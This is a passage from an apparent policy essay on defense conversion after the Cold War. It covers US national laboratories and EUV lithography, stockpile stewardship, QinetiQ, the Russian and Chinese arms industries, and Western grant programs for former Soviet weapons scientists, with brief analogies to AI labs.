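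Nobody knows how much good the agreements did. A survey by James Adams and colleagues found that corporate laboratories that considered CRADAs important produced significantly more patents. But those laboratories also spent more on research, and the survey left out small companies. Barry Bozeman and Michael Crow, who studied more than 330 projects at 27 large federal laboratories, found that CRADAs were considerably less likely than other kinds of cooperation to lead to a product. They suspected that political pressure had led the Energy Department's laboratories to sign agreements with poor prospects. GAO's *Technology Transfers* (1994) described ten successful CRADAs, including one on gene therapy, but none was at an Energy Department laboratory. GAO had asked the agencies to suggest the successes and did not look at the costs.

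The sharpest criticism came from the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995), written by a task force led by Robert Galvin of Motorola. The task force thought the laboratories were too large for their existing missions and were looking for new ones to protect their size. It called the idea that they could supply useful technology to a broad range of industries a myth. It found that companies liked CRADAs partly for the subsidy and that many could have obtained the same technology elsewhere. The task force also considered near-term work for industries outside national security, energy and the environment the least likely to succeed, because the laboratories were so far from those markets.

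Galvin's group wanted to turn at least some of the laboratories into nonprofit corporations with the government as their customer. It warned that this could make them as focused on the short term as "job shops for the private sector," and proposed guaranteed federal money for fundamental research to prevent it. Ham and Mowery's interviews suggest that the danger already existed under government ownership. In several of their cases, Livermore's researchers had taken on short-term jobs that did little for the laboratory's own mission because federal money was available.

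Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary accepted most of the Galvin task force's report, but its plan for new corporations had little chance in Congress. Butler Derrick, a former congressman on her advisory board, said the task force was dreaming if it thought Congress would hand over $6 billion and let the laboratories do as they liked, according to *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (AIP FYI, 1995).

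In *Privatizing Public Research*, the economists Cohen and Noll (1995) expected political trouble even from successful projects, because these would create losers as well as winners, and the losers could become powerful enemies. This soon happened with the largest CRADA.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon chips with light. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometers, which today's machines produce by firing a laser at tin droplets. Curved mirrors direct the light to a patterned mask and then to the chip, where it changes a light-sensitive coating. After developing the coating, the manufacturer etches the pattern into the material underneath.

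The Energy Department's laboratories developed extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing circuits on chips, in the late 1980s as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defense program. When the government cut their funding, American chipmakers feared the technology would disappear. In March 1997 Intel, Motorola and AMD formed a company that agreed to pay Sandia, Livermore and the mostly civilian Lawrence Berkeley laboratory $250 million to continue the work.

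Mowery thought this deal avoided many of the problems at Livermore. The chipmakers paid the whole operating budget, so they set the research agenda and the laboratories had no federal subsidy to pursue. The project was large enough to occupy senior scientists. Unlike many small companies, its sponsors could afford to send their own people to the laboratories and do related research in-house. The laboratories also had a reason to cooperate with one another, because the sponsors would keep paying only if the work went well.

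At an early meeting of Sematech, the American chip industry's research consortium, participants ranked extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography last among the possible successors to existing lithography. Two years later they ranked it first. Sandia National Laboratories' *Decades of innovation* says the three laboratories built the first complete EUV exposure machine, which was ten feet tall and weighed ten tons, within four years. Sandia designed and assembled it, Livermore worked on the mask and the mirror coatings, and Berkeley measured how the optics performed. Lennie Klebanoff, who led the contamination control team, compared keeping the mask clean enough to allowing nothing bigger than a basketball to land anywhere in the continental United States.

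None of the three sponsors made lithography machines or wanted to, so they needed an equipment company, and the strongest ones were foreign. Nikon had half of the world market for these machines, Canon had 29 percent, and ASML of the Netherlands had 10 percent. All the American companies together had less than 10 percent. When the sponsors began negotiating a license with Nikon, critics objected that a Japanese company could use research begun with American tax money to drive its American competitors out of business. Supporters replied that the chipmakers were paying for the work and should be free to choose the best supplier. They thought that export controls and the rules on manufacturing in the United States gave enough protection, as Schacht and McLoughlin describe.

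Galvin's task force had already sided with the supporters on the general question, arguing that companies should be able to use the laboratories' nondefense technology wherever it served their customers best. Galvin's own company, Motorola, later became one of the EUV sponsors and stood to gain from a free choice of supplier.

Nikon never joined, but the Energy Department admitted ASML in 1999, after the Dutch company promised to do some of its research and manufacturing in the United States. Silicon Valley Group, the most plausible American manufacturer, also took part, but ASML bought it in 2001. ASML and its suppliers then spent most of two decades making the technology reliable enough for factories. The leading chipmakers began mass production with it around 2019, and ASML became the only company selling the machines. Mowery had warned early on that American equipment companies might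 not be able to afford the development and customer support the technology required.

Sandia National Laboratories credits EUV with making recent progress in AI possible. The most advanced AI chips made today depend on EUV, because it is the only method in use for the 3-to-5-nanometer generations. But Nvidia's A100, on which companies trained many of the leading models of the early 2020s, was made with an older process that did not use EUV. Without EUV, AI would probably have developed more slowly and at greater expense.

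The EUV project was a success as defense conversion. A technology that began in missile defense became the basis of a civilian industry, and the chips it makes possible now run models that AI labs sell to the Pentagon, so spin-off eventually led to spin-on. The project was a failure for American equipment makers, but the US government kept some control after the technology went abroad. ASML still depends on American components, including the light source, and in 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the license ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China.

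### Keeping weapons skills alive

While the laboratories were signing CRADAs, the government was building a replacement for nuclear testing. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions after September 1992 but kept thousands of warheads, so it still had to check whether they would work as they aged and fix any that would not. It pays the weapons laboratories to do this without test explosions through a program called stockpile stewardship.

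Engineers take sample warheads apart and look for corrosion, cracks and other signs of age. If they find any, designers use computer simulations to estimate whether the damage matters and compare the results with records from more than a thousand earlier nuclear tests. They also run hydrodynamic tests, in which conventional explosives crush a mock-up of a warhead's first stage while powerful X-ray machines photograph it. Other experiments reproduce small parts of a nuclear explosion. The directors of the three laboratories report every year on whether they still have confidence in the weapons or need a nuclear test.

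The program was also meant to retain people. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force ranked attracting and keeping skilled scientists, engineers and managers as its first priority, ahead of inspecting the weapons. It wanted the laboratories to be able to shrink further if disarmament continued and to expand again if a threat returned. Stewardship is therefore a clear case of a government planning and paying to retain capacity. Ingalls, by contrast, kept its shipyard open with whatever civilian work it could find.

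How much capacity to retain was disputed. The task force thought the country had more warhead designers than it needed, and wanted Livermore to transfer most of its weapons work to Los Alamos over about five years. Livermore had designed only four of the eleven types of warhead then in the stockpile. The task force proposed that Livermore keep enough expertise to check Los Alamos's work for several years and to help detect foreign weapons programs, but did not think independent checking justified keeping two design laboratories permanently.

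The government kept both Livermore and Los Alamos. It built the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments, at Livermore. The task force had supported the project despite doubts about how well the laser would simulate a warhead's second stage. Livermore later became the lead design laboratory for two warhead programs, the W80-4 and the W87-1, so the capacity that the task force had considered surplus was available when the government wanted new weapons work. The task force may still have been right, since Los Alamos might have managed alone at lower cost.

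Simulation can preserve only some of what weapons designers learned from test explosions. The designers who had taken part in the tests retired, and their successors learned from records, experiments and colleagues. Some tacit knowledge was probably lost, and it is hard to measure how much without resuming the tests that simulation is meant to replace.

Stewardship probably also gave the laboratories less reason to look for customers in industry, since they again had a well-funded weapons mission. An AI lab that left military work could keep its model and most of its staff without such a program, but it would lose skills specific to military work, such as fitting a model into a classified network or testing it with soldiers.

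### Security and safety

By the late 1990s, some critics thought the Energy Department controlled the laboratories too tightly, while others thought it barely controlled them. Galvin's task force, one of the former, collected some forty anecdotes of excessive oversight and complained that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, made expensive recommendations without weighing the costs and benefits.

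Four years later, the argument had reversed. Reports that China might have illegally acquired nuclear weapons and radar technology from the laboratories led the administration and members of Congress to propose tighter security, according to *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs* (Utt, 1999). President Clinton asked a panel of his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former senator Warren Rudman, to investigate.

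In its June 1999 report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, Rudman's panel blamed a culture at the laboratories that held security in low regard and an Energy Department too confused and bureaucratic to correct it. In one case, staff took 45 months to fix a broken doorknob that gave access to classified information. The panel also thought some public accounts of the spying had presented possible damage as proven.

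The panel doubted that the department could reform itself, and recommended putting the weapons programs under a much more independent agency. Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration later that year. The Galvin and Rudman groups studied different subjects, but both described a department with many layers of supervision and nobody clearly in charge. Such a department could slow research with paperwork and still fail to keep the laboratories secure.

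In July 2004, staff at Los Alamos reported that two computer disks holding classified information were missing, and a week later a laser injured a student intern's eye. Neither the student nor the scientist supervising her was wearing protective eyewear. The laboratory's director, Pete Nanos, stopped almost all work on July 16 and blamed employees who thought the rules did not apply to them. Some operations did not resume until early 2005. The laboratory estimated that the shutdown cost $119 million, while the government's estimate was as high as $367 million.

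Investigators then concluded that the two missing disks had never existed and that someone had only created inventory bar codes for them. The department blamed poor record-keeping and weak management, and cut the fee it paid the University of California, which ran the laboratory, by about two-thirds. Brad Holian, a physicist at Los Alamos, disputed Nanos's diagnosis. He compared injury rates and argued that the laboratory was about as safe as similar ones. The laser accident was preventable, but one accident and an inventory error are weak evidence that the workforce was reckless.

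The government had already decided to open the Los Alamos contract to competition, and in 2006 a partnership of the university, the engineering company Bechtel and other firms took over. The problems continued under the new contractor. In 2014 a drum of nuclear waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico because workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The repository stopped taking waste for almost three years.

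These inquiries described failures in handling secrets, hazardous equipment and waste, and in managing the people who did those jobs every day. None of them put the main blame on civilian work.

### New owners and operators

Sandia had changed operators in 1993, after AT&T decided not to renew its contract. AT&T had run the laboratory since 1949 at President Truman's request, without profit or fee. After the breakup of its telephone monopoly in 1984, AT&T had to compete for customers, and it probably had less reason to do the government an unpaid favor.

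Martin Marietta won the contract and took over that October, six months after completing its purchase of General Electric's aerospace division. Much stayed the same for Sandia's staff, who still worked for the same subsidiary, in the same buildings and for the same government customer. But the new parent company received a fee and depended on the Pentagon for much of its other business. It also promised to help commercialize the laboratory's research, and set up a nonprofit in Albuquerque to help inventors start companies.

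Other laboratories' experience suggests that a new operator can increase cooperation with outside partners. Mowery reports that Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner studied the Energy Department's 23 largest laboratories and found that those that had recently changed contractors signed more CRADAs, though other factors may explain the correlation. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force saw a drawback to giving contractors more of a commercial interest, because an operator that hopes to profit from a laboratory's patents may bargain harder with the companies that want to use them.

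A company paid to run a laboratory also has an interest in keeping its contract. In 2015 Sandia's management company, by then part of Lockheed Martin, paid about $4.8 million to settle allegations that it had used federal money to lobby for a noncompetitive extension of its contract. Honeywell took over management of the laboratory in 2017, almost three decades after leaving most of its own weapons business.

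Britain sold most of its defense research organization. The Defence Evaluation and Research Agency had about 12,000 staff, whose work ranged from aircraft to chemical weapons defense. The government first considered privatizing nearly all of it, but American officials worried about sharing secrets with a private company. In July 2001 the government split the agency. About 3,000 people went to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, or Dstl, which remained part of the government and took on the most sensitive research and the job of giving the ministry impartial advice. The other roughly 9,000 went to QinetiQ, a company that could sell to any customer the government allowed.

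Dstl now covers defense science for all the armed services, apart from the nuclear program, according to the National Academies' *Globalization of Defense Materials and Manufacturing* (2018). Britain thus separated the work it thought only the state should do from the work it was willing to buy, while the American laboratories kept doing both.

The sale of QinetiQ became notorious for how much money its managers and a private equity firm made from it. In 2003 the Carlyle Group, an American private equity firm, paid £42 million for about a third of the company. Three years later QinetiQ joined the stock market at a value of about £1.3 billion. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in 2007 that the ten most senior managers had turned a combined investment of about £540,000 into shares worth £107 million. It found that these rewards went well beyond what was needed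 to motivate them, and criticized the Ministry of Defence for letting managers negotiate their share scheme with bidders during the sale. It also thought that taxpayers could have got a better price from Carlyle.

The auditors judged the business itself more favorably, finding that QinetiQ had grown and become viable as a private company and that the state had also profited from its remaining shares. But QinetiQ did not become a mainly civilian company. It still ran the ministry's test ranges under a 25-year contract, and many of the customers it gained through privatization were also buying for armies. In 2004 it bought Foster-Miller, an American maker of military robots.

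## Russian and Chinese arms industries that kept their military capacity

Britain could sell part of QinetiQ to private investors because the company had paying customers. Russia had a much larger arms industry but few paying customers of any kind after 1991. China had started adding civilian products to its arms factories more than a decade earlier, as its economy began to grow quickly. Both countries kept the ability to make weapons, China because it planned to and Russia because its government neither paid for conversion nor let the plants close.

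### Gorbachev's program and the collapse of orders

Soviet planners had long given arms factories priority for skilled workers and good materials. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to use that advantage to relieve shortages of consumer goods, and in January 1989 he announced cuts in weapons output. Air & Space Forces Magazine cited Soviet statements that about 400 defense plants, and 100 civilian plants that also made military products, were converting or planning to convert.

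Gorbachev's government assigned the defense plants more civilian production. Boris Yeltsin's government cut off most state support in 1992, then took a more gradual approach for the rest of the decade. None of these strategies worked particularly well, according to *Reevaluating U.S. Defense Conversion Assistance to Russia*. Russian officials thought conversion would cost $150 billion, about twice the country's GDP in 1992, and the government could afford very little of that.

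Arms orders fell much faster than new work arrived. Deputy Prime Minister Yegor Gaidar's January 1992 budget would have reduced arms purchases by 87 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Slashes Defense Budget* (1992). The actual cut that year was 67 or 68 percent. Defense Ministry figures in *The Future of the Defence Industries*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), show drops of 97 percent for tanks and field artillery, 80 percent for aircraft and 39 percent for submarine-launched missiles. Industry had delivered about 2,800 tanks to the armed forces in 1988. In 1992 the ministry bought 20, Andrei Kokoshin said in an interview in JPRS's *Defense Industry and Conversion* (1993).

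Yet Russian factories built about 675 tanks that year. Exports explain some of the difference, but SIPRI concluded that many plants were producing without orders. Some did so to keep their workers employed. Military output therefore fell more slowly than orders at first, as these figures from Julian Cooper's *Developments in the Russian arms industry* show (1991 = 100):

| Year | Military output | Civilian output | Employment |
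|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1992 | 63 | 96 | 90 |
| 1994 | 30 | 51 | 65 |
| 1997 | 14 | 29 | 41 |
| 2000 | 29 | 44 | 34 |
| 2004 | 41 | 66 | 29 |

The figure for military output in 1997 is somewhat higher than the 9 percent Cooper gave in his Harvard talk.

Cooper's figures also imply that civilian goods rose from just under half of the industry's output in 1991 to almost two-thirds in 1997, even though the plants were making less than a third as many civilian goods as before. Anyone who looked only at the share might have thought conversion was going well.

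### Why civilian goods did not fill the gap

Russian customers were buying less of almost everything. Industrial production fell 47 percent between 1990 and 1993, according to BICC, a German institute that studies conversion. BICC saw the defense plants' troubles as part of this wider industrial collapse. Imports took much of the remaining demand. The defense plants knew their home market and were close enough to repair what they sold, but they still lost much of the market for refrigerators and washing machines, according to *No Turning Back* (Gaddy 1996).

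The plants had little practice in finding out what customers wanted. Soviet planners rewarded managers for increasing the ruble value of their output, and because prices followed costs, a manager could do that by using more materials or more expensive ones. Goldman and Kapstein blamed this system for the bulkiness and poor quality of Soviet consumer goods. Designers could be even more isolated from customers. Oleg Bogdanov of Antonov, the Ukrainian aircraft design bureau, told a SIPRI workshop that the Soviet system had prohibited contact with them.

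Workers who relied on their plants for housing and medical care could not easily move away. Gaddy thought the plants could become profitable only by cutting most of these services and laying off many workers. Managers found that unthinkable, and city governments did not want to take responsibility for the services and the unemployed. By the spring of 1995 the authorities had declared more than 200 defense enterprises and institutes insolvent but had not put them through formal bankruptcy.

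The state also expected plants to keep idle lines ready for war. Almost every Soviet enterprise had a wartime production task and spare capacity to carry it out, according to Russia.Post's *Mobilization po-russki*. According to Russia in Global Affairs, Soviet commanders wanted this reserve because they assumed Western industry could quickly make up any weapons shortage once a war began.

Russia kept part of the system. SIPRI found that the state budget included payments to enterprises that had to maintain a "mobilization potential." The defense order for 1994 named about 600 plants the government considered essential to preserve. Such a plant had to look after machines and buildings it could not freely sell or use for anything else.

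Russia kept more arms factories and institutes than it could afford, and the army's weapons budget covered part of the cost through higher prices. In 2003 the industry used only 31 percent of its capacity, and a senior official later admitted that enterprises tried to charge the military for maintaining the rest. Julian Cooper also cites evidence that the government funded many worthless research projects to keep institute staff employed.

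Some plants did convert. Kuznetsov describes an electronic components plant in Vyborg, with more than 4,000 workers, that cut the military share of its output from 85 percent in mid-1991 to 5 percent in November 1993. The plant did surprisingly well, although it had to cut jobs. Electronic components have civilian buyers, as did the gears that American machine shops made. Kokoshin admitted that nobody could turn a Typhoon missile submarine into a civilian vessel, but he hoped its technology could help develop gas fields under the Barents Sea.

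### American aid to the plants

In 1992 the United States began paying to secure and destroy Soviet weapons through the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction program, which it later used for conversion as well. The Pentagon usually hired an American company to set up a joint venture with an arms plant. In 1994 it also gave a grant to the new Defense Enterprise Fund, a nonprofit that invested in such ventures. Separate programs supported individual weapons scientists.

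By March 1997 the Pentagon had paid out $143 million for conversion in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (1997). That included $51.7 million for the fund and $45 million for housing projects, mostly for demobilized missile troops. GAO reviewed 24 projects. Five had stopped operating and eight had not begun production. Of the seven in production, only four were moving forward and three were in serious difficulty. The remaining four were housing projects.

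Small markets and poor planning caused much of the trouble:

- **Laser pointers.** Belomo, a Belarusian maker of military optics, had 20,000 employees in 1993. Its joint venture employed 88 of its former defense workers to make laser pointers, and closed in 1996 after retail prices fell and Asian competition increased.
- **Hearing aids.** Istok, a Russian electronics plant, made a hearing aid for people with moderate hearing loss. The state agency that was supposed to distribute it could afford to buy only models for people with severe hearing loss.
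- **Cola.** The Pentagon chose a bottling plant for Mashinostroyenia, a maker of cruise missiles and intercontinental missiles. The company's managers said nobody had asked them, and they disliked such low-skilled work. The two sides abandoned the project.

Gidromash, in Kazakhstan, had the best result. The joint venture converted the whole factory from making submarine-launched missiles to making pressure vessels for very cold liquids and other industrial uses. It employed 374 former Gidromash workers and was selling its vessels in Europe.

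GAO could not confirm that any of the 24 projects had directly reduced the capacity to make weapons. Many of the projects each occupied a single abandoned building in an enormous complex, and GAO did not know whether weapons production had moved or expanded elsewhere. Pentagon officials hoped that successful ventures would persuade the parent companies to invest in civilian work instead of weapons.

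By the end of 1996, the Defense Enterprise Fund had invested $16.6 million and spent $6.8 million on operating expenses. Relative to its size, its expenses were about the same as those of similar American funds. It had not set the benchmarks its grant required, which made its success hard to judge. In one venture that its officials called successful, the American partner had bought out the Russian one. A later Pentagon inspector general's audit, quoted by the National Academies, found that the fund had missed its goals for supporting itself and needed a plan to sell or liquidate its holdings.

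After GAO suggested withholding large sums for Russian conversion until the first results were assessed, Congress took back $20 million from the 1995 appropriation for conversion, housing and the fund. In 1996 it banned further conversion aid under the program. American aid had been too small to convert an industry of this size, since the whole $143 million was about a thousandth of what Russian officials thought conversion would cost. But the failed ventures suggest that more money would have helped little without customers.

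### Arms exports in place of conversion

Exports were a more familiar way to survive. Goldman and Kapstein had doubted that Russia would soon become a major arms exporter again, because it could not assure buyers of maintenance and spare parts. Official figures collected by Julian Cooper show that arms exports fell from $16 billion for the whole Soviet Union in 1990 to about $3 billion for Russia in 1995. They recovered to $5.8 billion in 2004, which was well short of the Soviet level but important to plants with almost no orders at home.

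Russia exported about 20 percent of its military output in 1993-94, 35 to 40 percent in 1995-96 and about 75 percent in 2003. The main buyers were India and China, whose purchases included Su-27 fighters. Malaysia and South Korea also signed deals in the 1990s. Some of the early sales came from existing stocks, so they brought in money but were not evidence that the plants could still build the weapons.

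Exports preserved the parts of the Russian arms industry that made what foreign buyers wanted. Shipbuilding output rose 150 percent between 1999 and 2004, helped by orders from China and India, while munitions output rose only 20 percent and that industry was in serious crisis. Russia exported new weapons while its own forces relied on aging Soviet equipment. Relying on export income also made domestic plans less secure. When Sukhoi exported few, if any, complete combat aircraft in 2005, funding problems worsened for the new fighter it was developing for Russia.

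Conversion mostly failed to give the plants anything besides weapons to sell, so they had a strong reason to offer advanced weapons to any army that could pay.

### What the surviving plants contributed to rearmament

By the time Russia had money for rearmament, much of this capacity had decayed. The average age of the industry's workers rose from 39 in 1990 to 54 in 2004. A government official said 70 percent of the industry's basic assets were worn out, and inspectors rejected 21 percent of its output. In some high-technology fields, Russia could no longer make even the weapons it had made five years earlier, according to the Moscow Times' *The Conversion Crisis*, written in the mid-1990s.

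Russia later began a 20-trillion-ruble program to rearm by 2020, but its arms industry had too little of the kind of capacity it needed, despite having kept far too much on paper. When deliveries fell behind, Deputy Defense Minister Yury Borisov blamed sanctions, lost technologies and a shortage of production facilities, according to the Moscow Times' *Putin Warns Russian Defense Industry Not to Fall Behind*.

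The old plants were still useful after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment, Russia repaired stored equipment and ran its existing factories as hard as it could, but by early 2024 equipment production had leveled off, except for drones. *Russia's military-industrial complex* (Golts, 2026) argues that the Soviet stockpiles are nearly exhausted and the existing factories have reached their peak. In his view, President Putin must either build specialized arms plants or return to a Soviet-style mobilization economy. *Red Star Rising* (Connolly, 2026) finds that Russia is rebuilding the size of its arsenal without transforming the quality of its production.

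This makes it hard to say how much the retained factories contributed on their own, because a repaired tank counts toward wartime supply even though much of the work that went into it took place in the Soviet Union.

### China's civilian business

Chinese arms factories started with some of the same problems. The state paid them their costs plus 5 percent, so a factory that spent more earned more, according to *Chinese Views of Future Warfare, Part Three*. Civilian goods made up only about 8 percent of their output in 1979. Mao's government had also built many of the factories deep inland because it feared attack, which left them far from most customers.

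From about 1979 Deng Xiaoping's government had China's arms factories make civilian products as well as weapons, which was diversification more than conversion. In 1986 the Ordnance Industry Ministry said a third of its production lines were making nonmilitary goods, and it planned to raise the civilian share of output to two-thirds by 1990, as the Los Angeles Times' *Modernization Plan Moves China Away From Bombs and Toward Books* reported.

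*Peaceful Uses for Military Industrial Technologies*, a chapter of the Chinese government's 1995 white paper on arms control, put the civilian share of the whole defense industry's output at about 80 percent in 1994. The government had invested about 4 billion yuan in conversion to civilian production during the 1980s and more than 10 billion between 1991 and 1995. By then, arms makers produced 60 percent of China's motorcycles and 9 percent of its automobiles.

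According to the white paper, civilian output grew by 20 percent a year. If it did so for all 15 years, it grew about fifteenfold, and military output must have fallen by about two-thirds for the civilian share to reach 80 percent. This fits the government's statement that it had converted two-thirds of its military capacity to civilian work. But the government was advertising its record on disarmament, and prices in a partly planned economy make such shares unreliable. Many converted plants were also inefficient and struggled to compete.

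Civilian business helped the military side mainly by keeping factories open and expanding the equipment and skills they could use for both. Under the official rules, plants were supposed to spend most of the profit they kept from civilian goods on making more of them and on improving their workers' lives, so the money did not simply go into weapons. The military could still benefit, as it did in shipbuilding. In the early 2000s, China's two big state shipbuilders grew on both commercial and naval orders, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Defense Industrial Reform and the Navy*. One of them, China State Shipbuilding Corporation, raised its output by 65 percent in a year. The government also pushed both companies to sell shares in their civilian operations to pay for expansion.

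Civilian sales still bring in about half of the defense industry's revenue and profit, and perhaps 80 to 90 percent in the nuclear and ordnance sectors, according to NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University.

At first, Chinese officials mostly talked about moving military technology into civilian products. By 1995 they had released more than 2,500 defense technologies for civilian use. Foreign partners also brought knowledge into the defense industry through more than 300 joint ventures. As China's commercial companies improved, the military had more to gain from them. Hu Jintao began promoting "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and in 2017 took charge of a new commission to direct it.

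Fusion goes further than the 1979 policy by also trying to draw private companies and universities into military work. It has concentrated on research and done much less to open weapons procurement to private firms. Secrecy is also an obstacle, since a company cannot easily offer the military a technology without knowing what the military wants.

Much of the difference between Russia and China came from timing and growth. Chinese plants began making motorcycles and refrigerators for a country that was short of both and getting richer, and the state invested in the change. Russian plants lost their military orders while the rest of the economy was collapsing. This supports Goldman and Kapstein's view that conversion depends on growth. But China's experience counts against their suggestion that few plants ever convert, unless conversion means that a plant must stop making weapons. Melman held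 something close to that definition, and would probably have called China's policy false conversion.

An AI lab with a large civilian business is more like a Chinese arms maker than a Russian one, though it can keep military capacity in reserve without anyone planning it.

### Waste or insurance

Supporters of keeping spare arms capacity see it as insurance against a long war. Kokoshin called the industry's skilled workers the country's "golden reserve" and wanted to concentrate military orders in fewer, stronger companies that also made civilian goods. In a comparison of wartime production, The Republic of Agora (2025) credited Russia's success in raising output partly to a mobilization plan that Russia activated early in the war. European members of NATO had plenty of money but no such plan, and had trouble expanding production.

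Gaddy thought keeping this military capacity was too expensive. The plants let workers go faster than they gave up buildings and machines, so people who wanted to start new businesses lacked the tools. In his view, the idle assets cost Russia more than the subsidies did. Maintaining a reserve had already proved expensive for the Soviet Union, and SCEEUS's *Will Putin Start Compulsory Mass Mobilisation?* names the mobilization model as one reason the Soviet economy collapsed.

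The war in Ukraine strengthened the case for keeping some reserve capacity but did not justify the way Russia had kept its own. Through stockpile stewardship, the United States paid to preserve selected nuclear weapons skills. Russia tried to preserve hundreds of plants without the money to maintain them, and which ones stayed usable depended largely on exports. China's civilian sales covered much of the cost of keeping its plants open, which made its reserve cheaper to hold and harder for other countries to measure. A motorcycle factory that still has its weapons line looks like successful conversion in the output figures, but a neighboring country would have good reason to count it as part of China's arms industry.

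## Weapons scientists after their programmes closed: the Soviet Union and South Africa

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell what they knew to countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea. Foreign governments could count arms factories, and Russia's arms exports involved contracts and shipments. Scientists were harder to track because they could take their knowledge abroad on an ordinary passenger flight.

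*Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Christoff 2001), a GAO audit, reports that between 30,000 and 75,000 scientists had worked on Soviet weapons of mass destruction. Many could no longer live on their pay. Russian state funding for science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to a talk summarized in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. *From Crisis to Transition* (Gerber 2012) describes nuclear laboratory staff who went unpaid for more than five months and a laboratory director who killed himself in 1996. In a Carnegie survey of Russia's closed nuclear cities, reported by RFE/RL, 62 percent of respondents earned less than $50 a month.

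### Grants for civilian research

In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began work in March 1994. Teams of scientists competed for grants by proposing civilian projects, such as developing cancer drugs or making nuclear reactors safer. Each team had to include some weapons researchers. The center paid team members directly, at $20 to $22 a day, so three days on a project could earn them more than most people in the nuclear cities made in a month.

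*Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) reports that by December 2007 the center had funded 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants, at a cost of $785.2 million. That is about $11,300 per participant, including equipment and other costs. A sister center did similar work in Ukraine. The same GAO audit reported that the United States appropriated $227 million for the two centers between 1994 and 2001. This was considerably more than the Pentagon had spent by 1997 on converting Soviet arms plants.

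Russia later withdrew from the ISTC, which moved to Kazakhstan in 2015 and took on a wider security mission. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* describes the withdrawal as a sign that Russian scientists had lost political influence. ISTC's *Fact Sheet* now gives totals of more than 4,500 projects and $1.6 billion.

The grants usually covered only part of a scientist's time. According to a later National Academies account, a 1995 GAO audit was generally favorable but pointed out that most recipients still worked at institutes that developed weapons. These scientists could spend some days on a civilian project and the rest on missiles. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, considered the center a success because it had kept thousands of weapons scientists at home doing peaceful research.

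These judgments are compatible, because the center was trying to stop knowledge from spreading to countries such as Iran, and keeping scientists at Russian weapons institutes served that aim. The grants were much weaker as a way of converting the institutes to civilian work, and may even have helped Russia keep its weapons teams together.

### What Russian scientists said they would do

The most systematic evidence on whether the grants worked comes from a survey in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005) by Deborah Ball, who worked at Lawrence Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist. Between November 2002 and January 2003, a Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty institutes. It drew some names from ISTC lists of successful and unsuccessful applicants, and others from the institutes' personnel records. Half of the scientists had received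 Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied. Ball and Gerber oversampled ISTC applicants and weighted the answers to correct for this.

About 21 percent of the scientists said they would consider moving to North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq to work. The figure was 25 percent among those without Western grants and 12 percent among those with them. Ball concluded that "the programs work." Older scientists, women, and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing to go, while experience of weapons research made no difference to willingness.

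Scientists who said they would consider a job abroad would not necessarily have taken one, which would have required a job offer, an exit permit, and a decision about what to do with their families. The question also covered any work in the scientist's own field, so some who said yes may have been thinking of a university post. Some who said no may have been hiding their interest from a stranger.

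The survey also missed the people who worried governments most. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so they surveyed "open" ones, which did civilian as well as military research. Every institute in the sample had received ISTC money. Interviewers also had to replace 130 scientists who were working abroad or at distant sites, some of whom may already have left for good. In 2004 Ball and Gerber got 600 interviews in eleven closed biological institutes, but they had to use the institutes' own employees as interviewers. They left those answers out of their later article because the respondents probably knew their interviewers.

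The difference between 25 and 12 percent is hard to interpret as well. Scientists competed for the grants, and those who won probably already had better prospects at home and more friends in the West. Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to go. That could mean contact with Western colleagues mattered more than money, but the Russian grants were also small. The State Department, which oversaw American participation in the ISTC, paid for the survey. Ball and Gerber said officials never pressed them to shape the results.

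Sales of secrets appear to have been rare. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reported that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by then, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Nobody can be sure, since a sale that stayed secret would not appear in such an account. But one in five scientists would consider going, and few are known to have sold anything, which suggests that a great deal kept scientists from acting on the idea.

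### The money that missed its target

The US Energy Department ran its own programs, which were supposed to create lasting civilian jobs. One of them, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, began in 1998 and was for Russia's ten closed nuclear cities, where about 760,000 people lived. Russian officials thought these cities needed 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) found that the initiative had spent $15.9 million by December 2000, about 70 percent of it in the United States. Nearly all of the US share went to the national laboratories, mostly for overhead and salaries. In Russia, the initiative had created work for about 370 people, primarily part-time. About 40 percent of this work came through a new computing center in Sarov, where employees did contract research for Los Alamos while still working on weapons at the city's design institute. About half of the projects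 were not meant to create jobs for weapons scientists. They included medical equipment and school exchanges, which Energy Department officials hoped would make the cities more attractive to investors. None of the company officials GAO asked thought such projects would make their companies more likely to invest.

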